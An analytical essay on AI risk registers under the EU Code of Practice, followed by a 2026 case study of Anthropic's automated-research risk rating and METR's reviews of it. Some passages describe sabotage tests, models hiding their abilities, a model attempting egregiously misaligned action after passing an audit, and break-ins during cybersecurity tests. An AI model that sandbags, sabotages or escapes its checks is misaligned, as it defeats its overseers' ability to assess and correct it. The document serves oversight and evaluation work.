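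Developers also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the current one counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. The first exception leaves a gap because no scheduled review would prompt the developer to look for better testing methods. A better method would still require an updated report on an unchanged model, but only if the developer noticed it.

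### Anthropic's list

In the sabotage section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed 13 claims that its argument depended on and gave examples of what could undermine each one. These are five of them:

| Claim | Example of what could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual, without a dramatic jump in any one release | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous one, or an equivalent scale-up in its initial training |
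| Anthropic's tests would detect abilities that could defeat its alignment checks | A new method cuts Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate on any sabotage test by more than half, apparently because of real ability |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, the test of hidden harmful tasks |
| Staff can see what the model is doing | The model works in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
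| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Its scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning and then slowly fall, with no harmless explanation |

Most of these events are specific enough for an outsider with the right data to check. They are only examples, so other events could undermine the same claims. If one occurs, Anthropic doesn't necessarily start its assessment again. For a newly fine-tuned model, it suggests that repeating part of the alignment audit and capability tests may be enough.

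Another example on the list is a model that passes an alignment audit and then attempts an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed from July onwards look close to this, though people could disagree about whether they were egregious enough.

A developer should check the numbers against its own entries before copying them. The model in entry A failed 28 of the 40 tasks, so under a rule about halving failures, the entry would stay closed until the model solved at least 27, whereas the developer's threshold is 20.

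### Inheriting evidence from an older model

Testing a new model from scratch would be wasteful if it barely differs from the last one. Appendix 2 of the Code sets out when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", which reduces some of the developer's duties. The developer compares the model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also have enough information about the model and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

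The new model then has to meet three conditions: the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and no known difference could materially increase the risk. The developer can disregard a small gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

Small gains can add up. Suppose each new model solves two more of entry A's 40 tasks than the one before. A developer could attribute each gain to chance, and after four models the score would have risen from 12 to the threshold of 20 without anyone reopening the entry. It is unclear whether the Code permits such a chain. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that skipped parts of it because of its own "similarly safe" status would qualify.

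Anthropic's condition about a fivefold increase in training size has a similar weakness because it compares each model with the previous one. Three successive doublings would make training eight times larger without triggering it. Another condition on the list avoids this problem by comparing reasoning ability with a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The best protection is to compare every new model with the last fully tested model as well as its immediate predecessor. The comparison also needs enough data. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, a model whose true success rate was still 30% would solve 16 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

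Saturated benchmarks make it too easy to carry evidence over from an old model to a new one. If the old model scored 98% on a benchmark, the new one can hardly score much higher, even if it is far more capable. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this comparison, and that requirement should exclude saturated ones.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Each inherited link should therefore name the model the evidence came from, so that the developer can find every model that relied on it.

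### A new scaffold

Suppose the invented developer confirms that its account reviews work, which narrows entry A's range to between 3 and 6 successful attacks a year. It releases the model in October. In November, someone publishes a scaffold that runs security tools and plans attacks over many steps. The developer tests the model with this scaffold, and the model solves 24 of the 40 tasks.

This meets the first condition in the table, so entry A reopens. The model's score of 24 is above the threshold of 20, so the developer has to withdraw the claim that the model can't reliably find and use a weakness in a small company's network. The old range allowed for a doubling of the score, so 24 is at the top of what the developer expected. The success rate now ranges from 60% to 100%, which puts the estimate at 6 to 10 attacks a year and leaves no margin below the limit of 10.

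Even that estimate assumes the safeguards work as well against the scaffold as they did in testing, but none of the 200 test requests were sent through it. If account reviews caught none of the scaffold's requests, 1 in 20 would get through, and the estimate would be 30 to 50 attacks. The developer should rate the entry High and limit security work to vetted customers until it has retested the safeguards.

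Entry B stays closed because the scaffold's security tools are no use for the laboratory proxy task. A general-purpose scaffold would have reopened both.

### A new route

Suppose the scaffold never appeared, but the developer plans to sell the model through another company's platform, where the classifier won't run. The developer looks up the classifier in its list of safeguards and finds that it is linked to entries A and B.

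For entry A, the developer can count only refusal training as a safeguard on the new platform, so 1 request in 10 gets through. If a fifth of the 1,000 yearly attempts used that platform, the estimate would rise from 3 to 6 successful attacks a year to 8 to 17. If attackers noticed the difference and all moved there, it would be 30 to 60.

Entry B depends even more on the classifier, and the harm it describes could be irreversible. The developer should run the classifier on the new platform or switch off the model's help with biology there.

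Entry C doesn't reopen, because the developer never credited the classifier with any protection against manipulation. The developer does need to check that the cap on personalised messages works on the new platform. If it doesn't, Entry C would reopen.

The developer chose this change, so under the Code it should finish the review before the platform opens. It could not have reviewed the scaffold before release, because someone else published it without warning.

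### Fixed dates or events

Event-triggered reviews focus effort where something has changed, but they depend on someone noticing the event, recognising that it matters and telling the register's owner. The contractor platforms ran for eleven months without Anthropic's biology classifier, and no event prompted anyone to look. Slow changes are also easy to miss, because no single new model or tool seems important enough to trigger a review.

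Fixed review dates catch some of what people miss, but they can be too far apart. A developer that reviewed FrontierMath Tier 4 every six months from its launch would have done so only twice before the benchmark was saturated. Scheduled reviews also take time and can become a formality. A register with 100 links, each due for review every three months, would need about eight reviews a week.

METR's example framework combines scheduled and triggered reviews: the framework is assessed at least once a year or when something material changes. The Code does the same for developers' frameworks. This approach is also right for single links, with shorter intervals. The developer could review its capability tests every three months and its classifier tests every month, because classifiers change more often. Most reviews should take a few minutes, since the reviewer only has to check whether the fields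 and conditions still hold. Entry A's 40 tasks would come up for review on 1 December 2026, even if no one had reported a new scaffold.

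## One risk entry through 2026: automated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk entry on automated research was rated, reviewed externally and revised in 2026. Outsiders can follow these steps because Anthropic published much of its evidence and METR published its criticism.

In this scenario, AI models do so much research and development that technology advances dangerously fast. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described three ways this could lead to catastrophe. An authoritarian state could pull so far ahead in AI that it gained a lasting lead in weapons and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could use the technology they were developing. Models could also speed up AI research itself, which could bring on many other risks sooner. Anthropic thought the stakes could be several times higher than in its other threat models, and its staff had not agreed on a probability.

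### February: "very low"

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for weaker models. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so, and that this was enough to keep the risk low. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as robotics and cyberwarfare, because it understands AI research best.

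Its report listed five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Effect on the claim that it can't automate research |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark | Solved 21.24 on average | Weak support: it failed about half, but Anthropic gave no threshold |
| Internal suite 1: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near saturation on most tasks | None: the suite could no longer show a limit |
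| Internal suite 2: small versions of research projects like Anthropic's own | 0.613, with a rule-out threshold of 0.6 | Weakens it |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold | Main support |
| Tracking how fast models improve | Fairly steady progress over the past year | Some support, but Anthropic had low confidence in the estimate |

Opus 4.6 scored slightly above 0.6 on the second suite. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks, and that it was getting harder to show with tests how far the model was from full automation.

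The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked staff whether better scaffolding and tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The question was sensible because replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole company's research, so a model that can't do the first can't do the second. The three months also allowed for some better elicitation. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

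The second research suite provided the weakest link in February. Its result counted against the claim, but nobody could tell how strongly, because the suite's designer had set the threshold by judgement. Anthropic could have given the same tasks to its own entry-level researchers. If they had typically scored 0.9, the model would still have been well behind them. If they had scored 0.55, Anthropic would have had to explain why a model that beat them couldn't replace them.

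### May: METR's review

METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer it offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. A 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months would be poor support for calling the risk "very low".

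The answers were also less uniform than Anthropic's summary suggested. Eleven people chose the lowest option at first. Anthropic followed up with the other five and said they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a "no" because the person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this miscount a significant issue.

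Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias a survey, since those people might feel pressure to change their answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached its next safety level, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

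The inference from "the model can't fully automate research" to "the risk is low" was also weak, and a better survey would not have fixed it. METR agreed with the claim about automation but marked itself "uncertain" about whether it was enough. If models ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic's own threshold covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but most of the February evidence concerned only automation.

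METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking signs of acceleration directly, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and wanted an explicit argument that automating AI research would become dangerous earlier than automating fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any risky field. The lack of such reports is better evidence about automation than about acceleration, because outsiders might never hear that a company's own researchers were working much faster.

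The review also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. By May, the "very low" rating therefore did not apply to Anthropic's most capable model, and the entry needed a new rating more than a better survey.

### August: "low", with less confidence

Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research by one level, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The February rating appears in both that report's summary table and the section's conclusion. Accounts of the August report suggest that the rating was unchanged. rud.is wrote that automated research "stays at" low, and Axios mentioned a higher rating only for misalignment. The confusion may have arisen because Anthropic also used "low" more loosely elsewhere in the February report.

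Anthropic was less confident in the new rating because its best task-based tests were saturated. The remaining measures gave mixed results. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, equivalent to about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that Anthropic had not trained Model 2 for a broad range of skills and that the index therefore understated its value for research.

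Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if both of these are true:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

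This addresses METR's objection in May, because progress could double in speed long before anyone fully automated research. thezvi thought the new wording was harder to parse but fine. However, he argued companies should be much more reluctant to change their thresholds, especially when about to cross one.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Under the new threshold, a survey of staff productivity needs another step, because making researchers twice as productive would not make AI progress twice as fast. Cotra sets out a simple model of the difference. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments, which the model treats as equally important. If *L* is how many times faster AI makes the researchers, and *s* is the share of normal progress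 that comes from algorithms, then overall progress speeds up by

$$T = (1-s) + s\sqrt{L}$$

Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which puts *s* between a half and two-thirds. The median answer in the February survey was a 100% gain in productivity (*L* = 2), which gives a *T* of about 1.2 to 1.3, well short of doubling. The highest answer, 700% (*L* = 8), gives about 1.9 to 2.2.

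Anthropic could have recorded this calculation as a link in February. The link would have supported the claim that progress had not doubled, and shown that the claim depended on whose estimate was right. The calculation is rough. It leaves out that easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks sustaining a doubling takes about a tenfold labour speed-up. It also relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which METR distrusts.

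### What Anthropic published and what METR read

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2 and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

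Anthropic chose its wording because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, the weak step in August was going from this estimate to the statement that the company was below its threshold. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide range around it gives almost no reason to prefer "below" to "above". Publishing the range would have helped. Under the invented register's rule, the developer compares the top of the range with the limit, so Anthropic would have treated the threshold as reached.

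### November: low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August section. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to alert a company before the risk becomes high.

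METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed on the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index showed progress about 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

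Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the trend over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that trend, METR's factor of 2 would be about 1.7 by the policy's measure.

It also depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In October, METR tentatively put AI's share of the increase at 80%. If overall progress had doubled, AI alone would account for a 1.8-fold speed-up, short of a doubling. But under the policy, the doubling need only be plausibly due to AI, and 80% seems enough for that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

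Outsiders had the weakest evidence, since they could not see most of what METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for readers to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make continued acceleration much clearer, but only Anthropic had tested them. METR used the company's scores and did not ask to try the models itself.

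This link would have been stronger if METR had run its own tests on the unreleased models, or if Anthropic had given the full evidence to a second evaluator. Better measures of open-ended research would also help, since the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers.

### 10 November: a threshold met on expectation

At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met it. The company said it had reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 was dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it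 was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model and the amendment was about where the company expects its research to go.

There is good reason to act on a forecast, because published evidence lags behind the models it describes. The August report described models from mid-July, and METR's review of the report appeared almost four months after mid-July. A company that waited for published evidence of a doubling could have developed several newer models before it responded.

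Outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a company could choose when to announce one. The unpublished forecast is the weakest part of the case for the decision. Anthropic could strengthen it by stating how fast it expects progress to be, by what date, and what result would show that the forecast was wrong. It should also keep the threshold and the rating in separate fields, because the filing established that Anthropic had met a threshold, not that the risk was no longer "low".

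Outside tests may be less able to settle the rating next time. In May, METR's own results supported a rating that Anthropic's evidence could not. By 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR also found these capabilities harder to measure.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any entry:

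1. Which claim does the rating depend on most, and what evidence supports it?
2. Could the test have produced a result that raised the rating? Anthropic's survey could not tell a 1% chance from a 49% chance.
3. Which results counted against the claim, and why did the developer set them aside?
4. Did anyone change an answer or leave one out, and how did the developer count it?
5. Does the evidence cover every route to the harm, or only the one that is easiest to test?
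6. How far does the range of the estimate extend past the threshold?
7. Which models does the rating cover, and are people now using a stronger one?
8. Has the developer changed the threshold since the last rating, and would the old one give a different answer?
9. What did the outside reviewers see that readers can't, and which conclusions depend on it?
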